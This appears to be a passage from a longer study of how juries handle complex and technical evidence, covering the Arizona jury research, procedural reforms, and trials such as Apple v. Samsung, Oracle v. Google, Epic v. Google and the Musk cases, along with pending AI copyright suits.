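Courts almost never let researchers into the jury room. In 1998, the Arizona Supreme Court made an exception and allowed a team led by Shari Diamond to film 50 civil trials in Tucson, including the jurors' deliberations. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part. Lawyers and their clients were more reluctant, and only 22% of eligible trials ended up in the study. The judges recorded their own views during deliberations, before they knew the verdict. In the 46 trials that allowed a comparison, they agreed with the jury 77% of the time.

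*Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) analyzed the 829 written questions that jurors submitted for witnesses and judges. Of the 257 questions for experts, only 15 were about credentials or experience. Most of the others were about the substance of the testimony. In a malpractice case, a juror asked what else could have caused the damage and why the expert considered those causes less likely. Another juror asked how an engineer could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder in a crash without knowing his weight or how he had been sitting.

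In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, mock jurors seemed to rely on an expert's credentials when they couldn't follow the testimony. The Arizona questions suggest that real jurors at least try to do better, but don't rule out that they also rely on credentials. Jurors who do so have no reason to ask about an expert's qualifications, because experts usually begin by listing them. Jurors who are completely lost may not know what to ask.

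About 42% of all the questions were attempts to check one source against another, which Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking. Jurors asked whether an MRI scan showed the injury that a doctor said she could feel, what safety codes required, and whether other people in the car had been hurt. They assumed that witnesses on both sides had reasons to slant their testimony, and looked for evidence harder to manipulate.

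During deliberations, jurors also policed one another. When one juror suggested that an injured man might have been paid for the hours he missed, another interrupted to say this was speculation and they couldn't consider it. On 62% of the juries, at least one juror warned another not to speculate. Someone read the judge's instructions aloud on 46 of the 50 juries.

Diamond and colleagues also checked all 13,519 comments that jurors made about the law and found 79% accurate and 19% wrong. Most of the errors were misunderstandings, but about one in six came from jurors who understood a rule and resisted it. For example, jurors are not supposed to consider insurance, and the judges refused to let witnesses answer any question about it, but the juries still discussed it in 85% of the cases. Legal errors did not appear to affect most verdicts, though they had some influence on the damages that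 several juries awarded.

These were mainly ordinary disputes. More than half were about motor vehicle accidents, the median award was $25,500, and the researchers excluded trials that were likely to last more than twelve days. Experts testified in 43 of the trials, but many were doctors describing their own patients' injuries. Jurors who can ask a doctor sensible questions about a neck injury might still struggle with testimony about how a company trained a language model.

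### Notes, questions and early discussion

Many of the jury's difficulties come from the way courts run trials. Jurors traditionally listen in silence for days or weeks, hear the legal instructions at the end, and only then discuss the case with each other, which is a poor way to learn. Courts have tried several changes, and researchers have tested some of them in real trials.

**Note-taking.** Heuer and Penrod randomly decided which of their 160 juries could take notes. Taking notes did not clearly improve jurors' memory of the evidence, but it also didn't distract them or favor one side, as some judges had feared. Since note-taking does so little harm, there is no good reason to forbid it, especially in a trial that lasts for weeks.

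Heuer and Penrod also randomized whether jurors could submit written questions for witnesses. Jurors allowed to ask questions felt better informed, and the procedure helped most when the evidence or the law was complex. In a separate experiment with 239 criminal trials in Colorado, jurors who could ask questions were more likely to think they had enough information to decide correctly. Both results rely on jurors' own reports, so they don't show that verdicts improved.

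Diamond and colleagues found little sign in Arizona that jurors who can submit questions for witnesses waste time or start acting as advocates, as critics worry they will. The judge reads each question, discusses it with the lawyers and decides whether to put it to the witness. This process added an average of 34 minutes to a trial. About 8% of the questions (69) were argumentative, and a single juror probably wrote eight of them.

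The Seventh Circuit American Jury Project, in which federal judges in the Midwest tried out new procedures, produced similar results. Jurors there asked about 5.5 questions per trial day, compared with 5.3 in Arizona. The judges thought the number was about right in 60% of the trials and too high in 30%. But in seven other trials where judges allowed questions, nobody asked any. The judges in those trials had mentioned the procedure only once, at the start, and just 38% of their jurors later remembered that they had been allowed to ask. In the trials where jurors asked questions, the judges had nearly always invited questions after each witness.

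Despite these results, juror questions remained uncommon. Diamond and colleagues cite a 2006 national survey in which courts had allowed them in 15% of state jury trials and 11% of federal ones.

**Discussion before the end of the trial.** Since 1995, Arizona has let civil jurors discuss the evidence during breaks, as long as all of them are present and they reserve judgment on the outcome. Supporters hope that jurors will correct misunderstandings before these affect how they interpret later testimony. Opponents fear that jurors will make up their minds before the defence presents its case.

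Two teams tested the rule allowing early discussion by randomly assigning some juries to the old ban. Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman (2000) found that judges agreed with the verdict equally often under either rule. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, by Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, describes the second experiment, which included the filmed trials. That team detected no effect of early discussion on how much or how accurately jurors talked about the law in the 50 trials it studied. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* describes contrary research, in which early discussion biased the later deliberation. The case for this reform is therefore weaker than the case for letting jurors ask questions, which also helps them clear up confusion early but leaves the judge in control.

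### Summaries, instructions and verdict forms

**Interim summaries.** In a long trial, weeks may pass between an expert's testimony and the closing argument, when a lawyer explains why it mattered. Some judges let lawyers address the jury briefly during the trial, to introduce a witness or sum up what the jury has heard. Judges tried this in the Seventh Circuit project, and most of the jurors and judges involved thought it helped. Nobody has shown that it leads to better verdicts. It gives lawyers extra chances to argue, so judges usually limit the time and give both sides the same amount.

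Committees of lawyers and judges usually write standard jury instructions, and they worry more about reversal on appeal than about whether jurors will understand. Illinois once gave juries in death penalty cases a sentence with four negatives. When researchers test people on standard instructions, scores are often only a little above 50%, and former civil jurors in Wyoming scored 58%.

Rewriting jury instructions in plain English helps, and California has done this with its standard instructions. But Diamond and colleagues found that legal jargon was not the main cause of the errors in Arizona. Jurors had more trouble when separate instructions seemed to contradict each other, or when the instructions left out something they naturally wondered about, such as who would pay the lawyers. Judges may do more good by explaining why a subject shouldn't affect the award than by simply telling jurors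 not to think about it.

Arizona jurors also did better than the test scores would predict, perhaps partly because each had a copy of the instructions to consult. In a 2007 survey by the National Center for State Courts, juries had no written copy of the instructions in nearly a third of state trials and a fifth of federal ones.

Jurors returning a general verdict state only who wins and the amount of any damages, while a special verdict form requires them to decide one issue at a time. In the trials Heuer and Penrod studied, special verdict forms helped jurors more than judges' summaries of the evidence or comments on it.

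Moore's patent data suggest a limit to what special verdict forms can do. Most of her juries used them and still tended to give every answer to the same side. The questions were often broad enough to answer on instinct, such as whether the defendant had proved that an invention was obvious. If jurors first had to state what earlier inventions had included and how the new one differed, they would find it harder to give a sweeping answer, and an appeals court would have more to check. But longer forms create more chances for contradictory answers, and lawyers fight over the order of the questions because an early answer can end the case, as the first one did in *Musk v. Altman*.

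### Help from outside the parties' experts

All of these aids still leave jurors to choose between experts the parties have hired. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge can appoint another expert, whom both sides may question before and during the trial. The judge can tell the jury that the court appointed this expert. In civil cases the parties normally pay the fee, in shares the judge sets.

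Judges rarely appoint their own expert witnesses. In a survey published in 1993, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, found that only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so, and most of those had done it just once. In *Oracle v. Google*, a later software case, Judge William Alsup appointed the economist James Kearl to give an independent opinion on damages.

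Lawyers have good reasons to resist court-appointed experts. They choose and prepare their own experts but can't control the court's, and their client may have to help pay for testimony that loses the case. Judges who had used a neutral expert told Cecil and Willging that the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice. This is a benefit if the expert is right, but the jury loses much of its value as a check if the expert is wrong or has an undisclosed leaning. Finding someone neutral would also be hard in a field as small as frontier AI.

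Special masters are outsiders, often lawyers or retired judges, whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. They can sort out disputes over access to source code or confidential documents, but federal judges appoint them in well under 1% of civil cases. The Ninth Circuit's suggestion that a master could report to the jury has become harder to follow because, since 2003, Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has generally barred masters from making findings on jury issues unless the parties consent. Lawyers may object to masters for the same reasons they object to neutral experts, including cost.

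Technology tutorials are more common, at least in patent cases. Each side explains the technology to the judge before the judge interprets the patent, sometimes with animations or a live demonstration. The jury normally doesn't attend. Jurors often watch a short Federal Judicial Center video instead, which explains how patents work but not the invention in dispute. A joint tutorial for jurors on how language models learn would be useful in many AI cases, but it is hard to get opposing lawyers to agree on one. In a copyright suit, for instance, whether a model "stores" or "learns from" a book is close to the question the jury has to answer.

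The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* added guides to computer science and artificial intelligence, and the Federal Judicial Center distributes printed copies to federal judges. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the uses of AI, its risks and its implications for fact-finding. It also lists four groups of questions that a judge should be able to answer about an AI system in the context of the case. A judge who can answer them can more easily notice when an expert overstates what a system can do.

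Goldberg and Appel (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that advocates for business, complain that scientists with ties to plaintiffs' lawyers drafted parts of the new edition. Their objections began with the chapter on climate science. An AI company that loses a ruling on expert testimony may make a similar complaint about the AI guide if the judge relied on it.

The manual also affects jurors only indirectly. It can help a judge decide which experts can testify and how to word the jury instructions, but jurors don't receive a copy, and the rules forbid them to do their own research.

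## Patent, copyright and antitrust trials over software

Jurors are not allowed to do their own research, but they can use what they already know. In *Apple v. Samsung* (2012), the foreman was a retired engineer who held a patent, and at least one other juror found the case easier after he explained it. Courts spent years reviewing that verdict and others in disputes over Google's Android software, so it is possible to see which parts survived review.

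### Apple v. Samsung

Apple accused Samsung of copying the iPhone and iPad, and nine jurors in San Jose had to consider several kinds of legal right. Apple's utility patents covered how its software worked, such as the way a page bounces back when a user scrolls past the end. Its design patents covered how its products looked. It also claimed trade dress, an overall appearance that buyers associate with one company. Samsung replied that Apple had infringed some of Samsung's patents.

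Before closing arguments in Apple v. Samsung, Judge Lucy Koh read the jurors 84 instructions that filled 109 pages, according to Fortune's *The judge's 109-pp instructions to the Apple v. Samsung jury* (2012). The verdict form had 20 pages and, according to Courthouse News' *Jurors Face Daunting Task in Tech Trial*, more than 700 individual questions. Fortune's *Apple v. Samsung II* (2014) reprinted one of these questions, which required jurors to decide, product by product, which of three Samsung companies had diluted the iPhone's trade dress.

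The jury took two and a half days. At eight hours a day, that is less than two minutes per question, though many questions repeated an issue for another device. Habenicht reports in *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., LTD* that the jurors found Samsung had infringed six of Apple's seven patents, five of them willfully, and awarded $1.05 billion. They rejected Samsung's argument that the patents were invalid. But they cleared Samsung of copying Apple's patented tablet design, so they did not decide every question for the same side, which Moore suspected some patent juries of doing. They also awarded about $2.5 million for two devices they had found did not infringe, and Koh had to send them back to correct this.

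Velvin Hogan, the jury foreman in Apple v. Samsung, said the jury had moved quickly because some members had legal and engineering experience, according to the ABA Journal's *Jury Foreman in $1B Apple Case Said Jurors' Legal and Engineering Experience*. He also said they had wanted the award to be "painful, but not unreasonable". Judge Lucy Koh had told them that patent damages are meant to compensate the owner, not to punish the infringer.

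Another juror, Manuel Ilagan, said the jury got stuck on whether earlier inventions made Apple's first patent invalid, until Hogan talked them through his own experience with patents. He added that they "skipped that one" because it was "bogging us down". Techdirt's *Apple/Samsung Jurors Admit They Finished Quickly By Ignoring Prior Art* (2012) took this to mean the jury had ignored the question. But the jurors did answer it on the form, so Ilagan may have meant that they came back to it later.

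Hogan's account is more worrying. Freddi Mack, writing for the University of Miami's law review, reports that Hogan asked himself whether he could defend the patent if it were his. Hogan also said in an interview that an earlier program did not count against Apple's patent because it could not run on the same processor, but patent law has no such rule. A juror like Hogan can act as an expert witness without being screened by a judge or cross-examined by lawyers. The foreman of the deadlocked *ILC* jury thought such cases needed jurors with technical training, and this is a risk of choosing them.

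Samsung asked for a new trial because Hogan had not mentioned during voir dire that Seagate, his former employer, had once sued him. Samsung had since become a major Seagate shareholder, which might have given him a grudge. Elmer-DeWitt (2012) reports in *Jury misconduct issue in Apple v. Samsung is over in 83 sec* that the issue took up little more than a minute of a hearing that December. Koh rejected the challenge, reasoning that Samsung could have found the old lawsuit before the verdict. She also could not use what Hogan had said about the deliberations, because federal evidence rules bar most testimony about how jurors reached their decision, even when a juror has described a legal mistake to reporters.

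The award changed repeatedly over the next six years:

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | First jury | $1.05 billion |
| March 2013 | Judge Koh | Struck about $450 million, later reduced to $410 million, and ordered a new trial on that part |
| November 2013 | Second jury | $290 million in place of the $410 million, for a total of about $930 million |
| May 2015 | Federal Circuit | Removed $382 million for trade dress, leaving $548 million |
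| December 2016 | Supreme Court | Set aside the $399 million for design patents |
| May 2018 | Third jury | $539 million, after which the companies settled |

Fortune blamed the reduction of the first award on errors Hogan made in filling out the form, but Koh found two deeper problems. First, the jurors had based their award for one phone on Samsung's profits, which the law doesn't allow for a phone that infringes only utility patents. Koh could tell because the form listed a separate figure for each product. Second, Apple's damages expert had counted sales made before Apple notified Samsung of most of the patents, and the jurors had no easy way to subtract those sales.

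The Supreme Court's 2016 ruling corrected an error by the lower courts rather than by the jurors. The owner of a design patent can recover the infringer's total profit on the "article of manufacture" that carries the design. The lower courts had assumed that the article was the whole phone, but the justices held unanimously that it could be a single component. Although this rule was more favorable to Samsung, the third jury awarded $533 million for the design patents, up from $399 million.

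The jury's findings that Samsung had infringed Apple's patents survived on appeal. Appeals courts defer heavily to juries, so this mainly shows that the findings were reasonable. The damages held up less well, partly because Apple's expert gave the jurors a flawed calculation and partly because the jurors misapplied the law.

### Who decides whether copying is fair

Jurors in the dispute between Oracle and Google had a much shorter verdict form but a harder concept to understand. Google wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to write apps for Android, so it copied about 11,500 lines from Java's application programming interface (API), a system of short commands that call up ready-made code. For example, a command containing the word "max" finds the larger of two numbers. The copied lines connect each command to the code that carries it out, and Google wrote that code itself.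 Oracle, which had bought the company that created Java, sued in 2010.

Google's main defence was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), a jury heard six weeks of evidence in 2012, rejected Oracle's patent claims and found some copyright infringement, but deadlocked on fair use. Judge William Alsup then ruled that copyright did not protect the copied lines. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling and ordered another trial on fair use.

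In 2016 a second jury had to decide only whether Google had shown that its copying was fair use. It heard evidence for a week, deliberated for three days, and found for Google. The Federal Circuit reversed again. It assumed that the jury had resolved every factual dispute in Google's favor, but held that judges make the final decision on fair use and that this copying was not fair.

The Supreme Court agreed that judges make the final decision on fair use but ruled six to two for Google. It explained that jurors decide the underlying facts, such as how much the defendant copied and whether the copying harmed the market for the original, and judges must respect those findings. Whether the facts amount to fair use is mainly a legal question, because judges created the doctrine and each ruling guides later cases. The Court also held that this division does not violate the Seventh Amendment, which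 bars judges from re-examining facts a jury has found but lets them correct the jury's view of the law.

The second jury's answer prevailed, but only because six justices independently reached the same one. It is hard to say that the case was too difficult for the jurors, since they agreed with the majority of the Supreme Court while the specialist judges of the Federal Circuit did not. But when judges disagree like this, there is also no clear right answer against which to check a jury.

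Since the jurors answered only a single yes-or-no question on fair use, nobody knew what they had concluded about the harm to Java's market or any other factual issue. The Federal Circuit dealt with this by assuming the facts most favorable to Google, but that assumption gives later judges little help. If a judge wants a jury's view of the facts to shape the ruling on fair use, the verdict form should have a separate question for each important fact.

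### What is left for jurors in suits over AI training

The same division between judge and jury applies when authors, musicians or publishers sue an AI company for training on their work. Jurors may first have to settle disputed facts, such as whether the company could have bought a license for training. If no facts are in dispute, the judge can decide the whole question at summary judgment, and there may be no trial.

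As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a suit over AI training. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August. In July, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) listed three decisions on AI training and fair use, all made by judges.

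One of the three cases came close to a jury. Thomson Reuters accused the startup Ross Intelligence of training an AI search tool on headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion) from Thomson Reuters' legal database. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely denied summary judgment because the parties disagreed about the facts, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. In August 2024, shortly before the trial was due to start, he postponed it and invited new arguments. In February 2025 he ruled that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

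Bibas compared these headnotes with the training material himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that Ross had copied them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, he wrote that he did not need an expert because "as a lawyer and judge, I am myself an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes". That makes sense for headnotes, but a judge has no such advantage with novels or pop songs, whose ordinary users are people like the jurors. Bibas had first thought that a jury had to resolve the dispute, and his change of mind shows how unclear the boundary between questions for a judge and questions for a jury can be.

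The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company copied material to compete with its owner. It was the first American appeals decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But Ross's tool only retrieved passages from existing court opinions, so other courts may rule differently on a chatbot that writes new text.

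In 2025, a judge ruled for Meta on fair use in a suit brought by authors, mainly because they had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. Contreras attributed the result to "poor lawyering" and listed the case as awaiting trial on other issues. Some suits end even earlier. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers over code taken from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, because they had not made clear that their complaint was about the code's use in AI training (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*).

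The large group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft is at the summary judgment stage. The judge set a deadline of November 6, 2026, for the last briefs but no hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). If he decides the training was fair use, jurors may never hear the main claim.

If an AI company loses on fair use, however, jurors could have great power over the damages. Instead of proving what they lost, copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which by law normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. In *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998), the Supreme Court held that either side can have a jury choose the amount. The defendant in that case had asked for a jury, but a judge set the damages at $8.8 million for 440 television episodes. After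 the Supreme Court's ruling, a jury awarded $31.7 million.

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over its library of pirated books, partly because a jury would have chosen the damages and neither side could predict the amount with much confidence. The settlement covered about 480,000 works. An award for that many would be about $360 million at the ordinary statutory minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. Juries have not decided any AI copyright disputes, but they have influenced them because companies settle partly to avoid jury trials.

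### Epic's two lawsuits

Nobody knows how jurors would have decided the AI copyright cases that judges ended. Epic Games' suits against Apple and Google allow a rare comparison, because Epic brought similar claims before a judge in one case and a jury in the other. In 2020, Epic hid code in its game *Fortnite* that let players avoid the 30% commission Apple and Google charged on purchases. Both companies removed the game from their app stores, and Epic sued each of them, claiming that they had illegally shut out competition in app distribution and payments.

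Epic wanted court orders rather than money from Apple and Google, so it had no right to a jury in either case. Epic and Apple agreed to let Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over *Musk v. Altman*, decide their case. Google countersued Epic for damages and demanded a jury. Other plaintiffs with damages claims against Google joined the litigation and later settled. A few days before the trial, Google asked for a judge to decide the case instead, but Judge James Donato refused because the facts behind the two sides' claims overlapped heavily. Google then dropped its own claims from the trial, which left the jury to decide only Epic's request for a court order. Judge Margaret McKeown (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, upheld the use of a jury for the Ninth Circuit, noting that Google had never asked Donato to make the jury advisory.

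| | *Epic v. Apple* | *Epic v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Judge Gonzalez Rogers, 2021 | Nine jurors, 2023 |
| Market | Game transactions on mobile devices | App distribution and in-app billing on Android |
| Rival app stores | Apple did not allow them | Google allowed them but discouraged their use |
| Federal antitrust claims | Apple won | Epic won |
| Ninth Circuit | Largely affirmed, 2023 | Affirmed, 2025 |

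The market definition determined how dominant each company looked. Google's store handled 95% of Android app downloads in the United States, so it had few serious rivals in a market limited to Android. In the Apple case, Epic argued for a market of Apple devices alone, while Apple proposed all digital video games. Gonzalez Rogers chose a market between the two, in which Apple and Google competed. She found that Apple had considerable power in that market, but that Epic had not proved Apple was a monopoly.

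Google complained that the jury's market definition contradicted the judge's in the Apple case (Fortune, 2025). McKeown replied that two companies can compete in a broad market but not in a narrower one inside it. For example, McDonald's and Chick-fil-A both sell fast food, but only McDonald's sells hamburgers. She also thought the facts of the two cases differed. Apple makes its own phones, which had no competing app stores at the time of its trial. Google licenses Android to other manufacturers, so it had to persuade them and app developers to favor its store.

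Those efforts gave Epic much of its evidence. Google's Project Hug gave 22 leading game developers cash and other benefits in exchange for not launching games on any other Android app store. Google also proposed a deal with Samsung that Samsung's staff understood as a way to "[p]revent unnecessary competition". People who tried to download an app from a website could see up to 14 warning screens, whether or not the site was trustworthy. More than a third of those who tried to get *Fortnite* that way gave up after seeing the warnings. The jurors also learned that Google had let employees' chat messages be deleted automatically, and Donato told them they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google.

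The trial lasted 15 days and included 45 witnesses. The jury deliberated for less than four hours before finding unanimously for Epic. That is very fast for a case about market definition, but jurors may simply have found the evidence of secret deals convincing.

Epic's loss before a judge and later win before a jury do not show that juries are harder on big companies. Epic presented different theories and documents in the second case, and its lawyers had had two years to learn from the first. A judge might well have ruled against Google on the same evidence. Judge Donato heard all of it, let the verdict stand and made findings of his own to support an order opening Android to rival stores. His rulings are weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be, because he had to accept the jury's findings on facts that also bore on the claims left for him to decide.

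The two decisions differed more clearly in what they left for the appeals court to check. In Epic v. Apple, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote a long opinion, and the Ninth Circuit found a mistake in her reasons for rejecting one of Epic's proposed markets, though the mistake did not change the result. The jurors in Epic v. Google gave no reasons, so the Ninth Circuit could examine their instructions and the evidence, but not how they had settled on an Android market.

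The Supreme Court refused to pause Donato's order in October 2025. The next month, Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would change the order's terms.

### Google's AI chips in a criminal trial

The Epic jurors mostly had to understand business deals, but in January 2026 a San Francisco jury had to assess documents about AI hardware. Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking trade secrets to build a startup in China. Because the case was criminal, it had 12 jurors and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

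Prosecutors sorted the 105 disputed documents into seven categories, all concerning how Google designs, builds and connects the specialized chips in its AI supercomputers. In closing, they argued that the technology was valuable because it would save a competitor time. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman said expert witnesses had testified that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars on that process. Jurors could follow this argument without knowing how to build a chip, but they had to trust the experts' judgment of how useful the documents were.

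Ding had told investors that he could build a supercomputer that replicated Google's technology. The prosecutors also told the jury that when potential investors asked for more technical detail, he uploaded more of Google's files to his computer.

Much of the defence was also non-technical. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and that some had no confidentiality notice. Some of the information had already appeared in patents. Fondo also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell any of it, and that the government was asking jurors to speculate about Ding's intentions.

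The jury convicted Ding on all seven counts of trade secret theft and all seven of economic espionage after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jurors probably worked through the seven categories rather than each document, which would have left them less than two minutes per document, about the same as the *Apple v. Samsung* jury spent on each question. They may also have found the evidence of what Ding did and what he told investors so strong that the technical details hardly mattered. In that case, the quick verdict is weak evidence of whether they could have chosen between two engineers who disagreed about how the chips worked.

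## Jury selection in three trials involving Elon Musk

Elon Musk has gone before three federal juries in the Bay Area since 2023, and each time many prospective jurors already had strong views about him. He was the defendant in two securities fraud trials, winning the first and losing much of the second. In the third trial, *Musk v. Altman*, he was the plaintiff and lost. Each judge had to decide how much dislike of Musk should disqualify a juror.

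### How the law deals with biased jurors

A lawyer who challenges a juror for cause must show actual or implied bias. Actual bias is a state of mind that would stop the juror from deciding fairly, and the judge looks for it in the juror's answers and manner. Judges presume implied bias when a juror has a close connection to the case, such as being a party's employee or relative, even if the juror promises to be fair. In *United States v. Gonzalez* (2000), the Ninth Circuit also found implied bias in a cocaine trial, where a juror's former husband had used and sold the drug, which was one reason for their divorce. When the judge asked whether she could be fair, she said only that she would try.

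Someone who lost a job at Twitter after Musk bought it might have implied bias, but for most people who disliked him from a distance, the only question was actual bias. The Supreme Court held in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961) that jurors may arrive with an opinion as long as they can lay it aside and decide on the evidence. The trial judge decides whether to believe a juror who promises this, and appeals courts rarely disagree because they have only a transcript. Courts still rely on such promises, although experiments on juror rehabilitation suggest that they are a poor guide to verdicts.

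Federal law also gives each side in a civil case three peremptory challenges, and judges sometimes allow more.

A party who thinks the whole community is hostile can ask for a trial somewhere else, but judges seldom agree. The leading case is *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, wanted his criminal trial moved out of Houston, where thousands of people had lost their jobs when the energy company collapsed. According to The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, the Supreme Court asked whether the trial judge should have presumed that no Houston jury could be fair, and whether prejudice had actually affected the jury that sat.

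The Court answered no to both questions. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, it rejected the presumption because of Houston's size, the nature of the news coverage, the time since Enron's collapse, and the jury's acquittal of Skilling on several counts. Justice Samuel Alito (2010) argued in a concurrence that there is no violation unless a biased jury actually sits. Three justices dissented, partly because the judge had spent only five hours picking jurors in such an angry city. One of the dissenters was Stephen Breyer, whose younger brother Charles later presided over Musk's second trial.

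Musk's trials were civil, so the constitutional rules differ slightly from those for criminal trials. A federal judge can move a civil suit for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice, but a litigant who complains about hostile jurors must still meet a high standard.

After the verdict, bias is much harder to prove, because Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars most testimony about deliberations, as it did in *Apple v. Samsung*. The rule makes exceptions for outside information that reached the jury, outside pressure such as a bribe, and mistakes in filling out the verdict form. In *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), a juror in a road accident case reported that the foreperson had told the others that her daughter had caused a fatal crash and that a lawsuit would have ruined the daughter's life. The injured man argued that the foreperson had lied in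 voir dire about her ability to be fair. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to let him use the juror's account.

The rule protects jurors from harassment by losing parties and lets them speak freely. But a losing party then has to look for signs of bias outside the jury room, mainly in what jurors said during selection and wrote on the verdict form.

### A request to move the trial to Texas

In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private at $420 a share. The buyout never happened, and investors sued over their losses. Judge Edward Chen ruled before the trial that the tweets were false, so the jurors had to decide only the remaining questions, including whether the tweets had mattered to investors.

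Musk asked Chen to move the trial to Texas, where Tesla now had its headquarters, arguing that hostile coverage of his Twitter takeover had biased the local jury pool. Chen refused a few days before jury selection in January 2023 (Liedtke, 2023, *Jury seated in trial against Elon Musk was selected from a pool*). Written questionnaires had identified people with extremely hostile or friendly views of Musk. Chen and the lawyers questioned seven prospective jurors away from the rest, so that their opinions would not influence the others. Their descriptions of Musk included "narcissistic", "a mercenary" and "a genius".

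Musk had asked to move the trial to Texas, but Judge Edward Chen kept it in San Francisco and seated nine jurors in five hours. After a three-week trial, they deliberated for less than two hours and found Musk not liable.

### San Francisco and Oakland in 2026

*Pampena v. Musk* is a class action by people who sold Twitter shares in 2022 while Musk was publicly wavering over buying the company. Jury selection took place about two months before that in *Musk v. Altman* and had very different results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Twitter Trial Gets Jurors Who Can Set Aside Feelings* (2026) and *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine* (2026).

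| | *Pampena v. Musk* | *Musk v. Altman* |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | February 19, San Francisco | April 27, Oakland |
| Judge | Charles Breyer | Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers |
| Prospective jurors in the pool | 93 | 40 |
| Removed after saying they could not set their feelings aside | Nearly 40 | 1 |
| Peremptory challenges per side | 6 | 5 |
| Jurors seated | 9 | 9 |
| Time taken | More than five hours | Five hours |
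| Effect of the verdict | Binding | Advisory |

Musk was unpopular in both February and April, but the two judges selected jurors differently. Breyer asked the whole room who could not be fair and let anyone who raised a hand go home, which may have tempted some people who just didn't want to sit through a three-week trial. Gonzalez Rogers had summoned about 100 people and sent out questionnaires to filter out those with the strongest views, which probably explains why only 40 were left. She then questioned people individually, and it is harder to tell a judge face to face that you can't be fair. The number of jurors who admit bias is therefore a poor measure of how biased a community is.

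Even so, Breyer's figure of roughly four in ten was high, falling between those in two earlier Supreme Court cases. In *Murphy v. Florida* (1975), the trial judge had excused 20 of 78 people because they had an opinion about the defendant's guilt, and the Court saw no sign of an unfair trial. In *Irvin*, where the Court overturned a murder conviction, the trial judge had excused 268 of 430, and eight of the twelve jurors who sat had said they thought the defendant was guilty. But many people in Breyer's pool disliked Musk without having decided whether he had defrauded anyone.

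Each side in Oakland almost certainly had five peremptory challenges, but reports differ on whether OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, used all of his. The Mendocino Voice reported that the judge allowed five, and that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used all five while Savitt used four. Bloomberg Government, which had written three days before selection that each side would have four, reported on the day that both sides used five.

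### How much dislike is too much

Breyer compared Musk to the president of the United States and said he could search the whole country without finding jurors who had no view of him. He therefore asked prospective jurors whether they could set their views aside, and did not always accept their answers. He dismissed a man who claimed to be impartial but objected to "the existence of billionaires", and a woman who hated how Musk had fired Twitter's content moderators. Some people who sympathized with Musk were also dismissed, including a woman who thought he was a "brilliant scientist".

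Musk's lawyer Stephen Broome objected that Breyer was keeping people whom any other court would remove. He said so many in the pool hated Musk that "we're becoming desensitized". In an ordinary case, a prospective juror who wrote that they hated the defendant would be removed without argument. *Defendant's Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (Spiro, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Breyer acknowledged setting a higher bar for removal because so many people had strong views about Musk. Breyer also said that he had never seen questionnaires like these, and that in another part of the country he "might get a different panel".

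In principle, Broome was right. Jurors who hate the defendant are not impartial, even if the other jurors hate him too. Breyer may not have been able to find nine people with no opinion of Musk, but he could have looked for nine who didn't hate him. In Verasight's poll, about two thirds of Americans did not have a very unfavorable opinion of Musk. That share is probably lower in San Francisco, but the court could have summoned more people. Selection would have taken longer, and Breyer would have had to be equally strict with Musk's admirers to avoid tilting the jury in Musk's favor.

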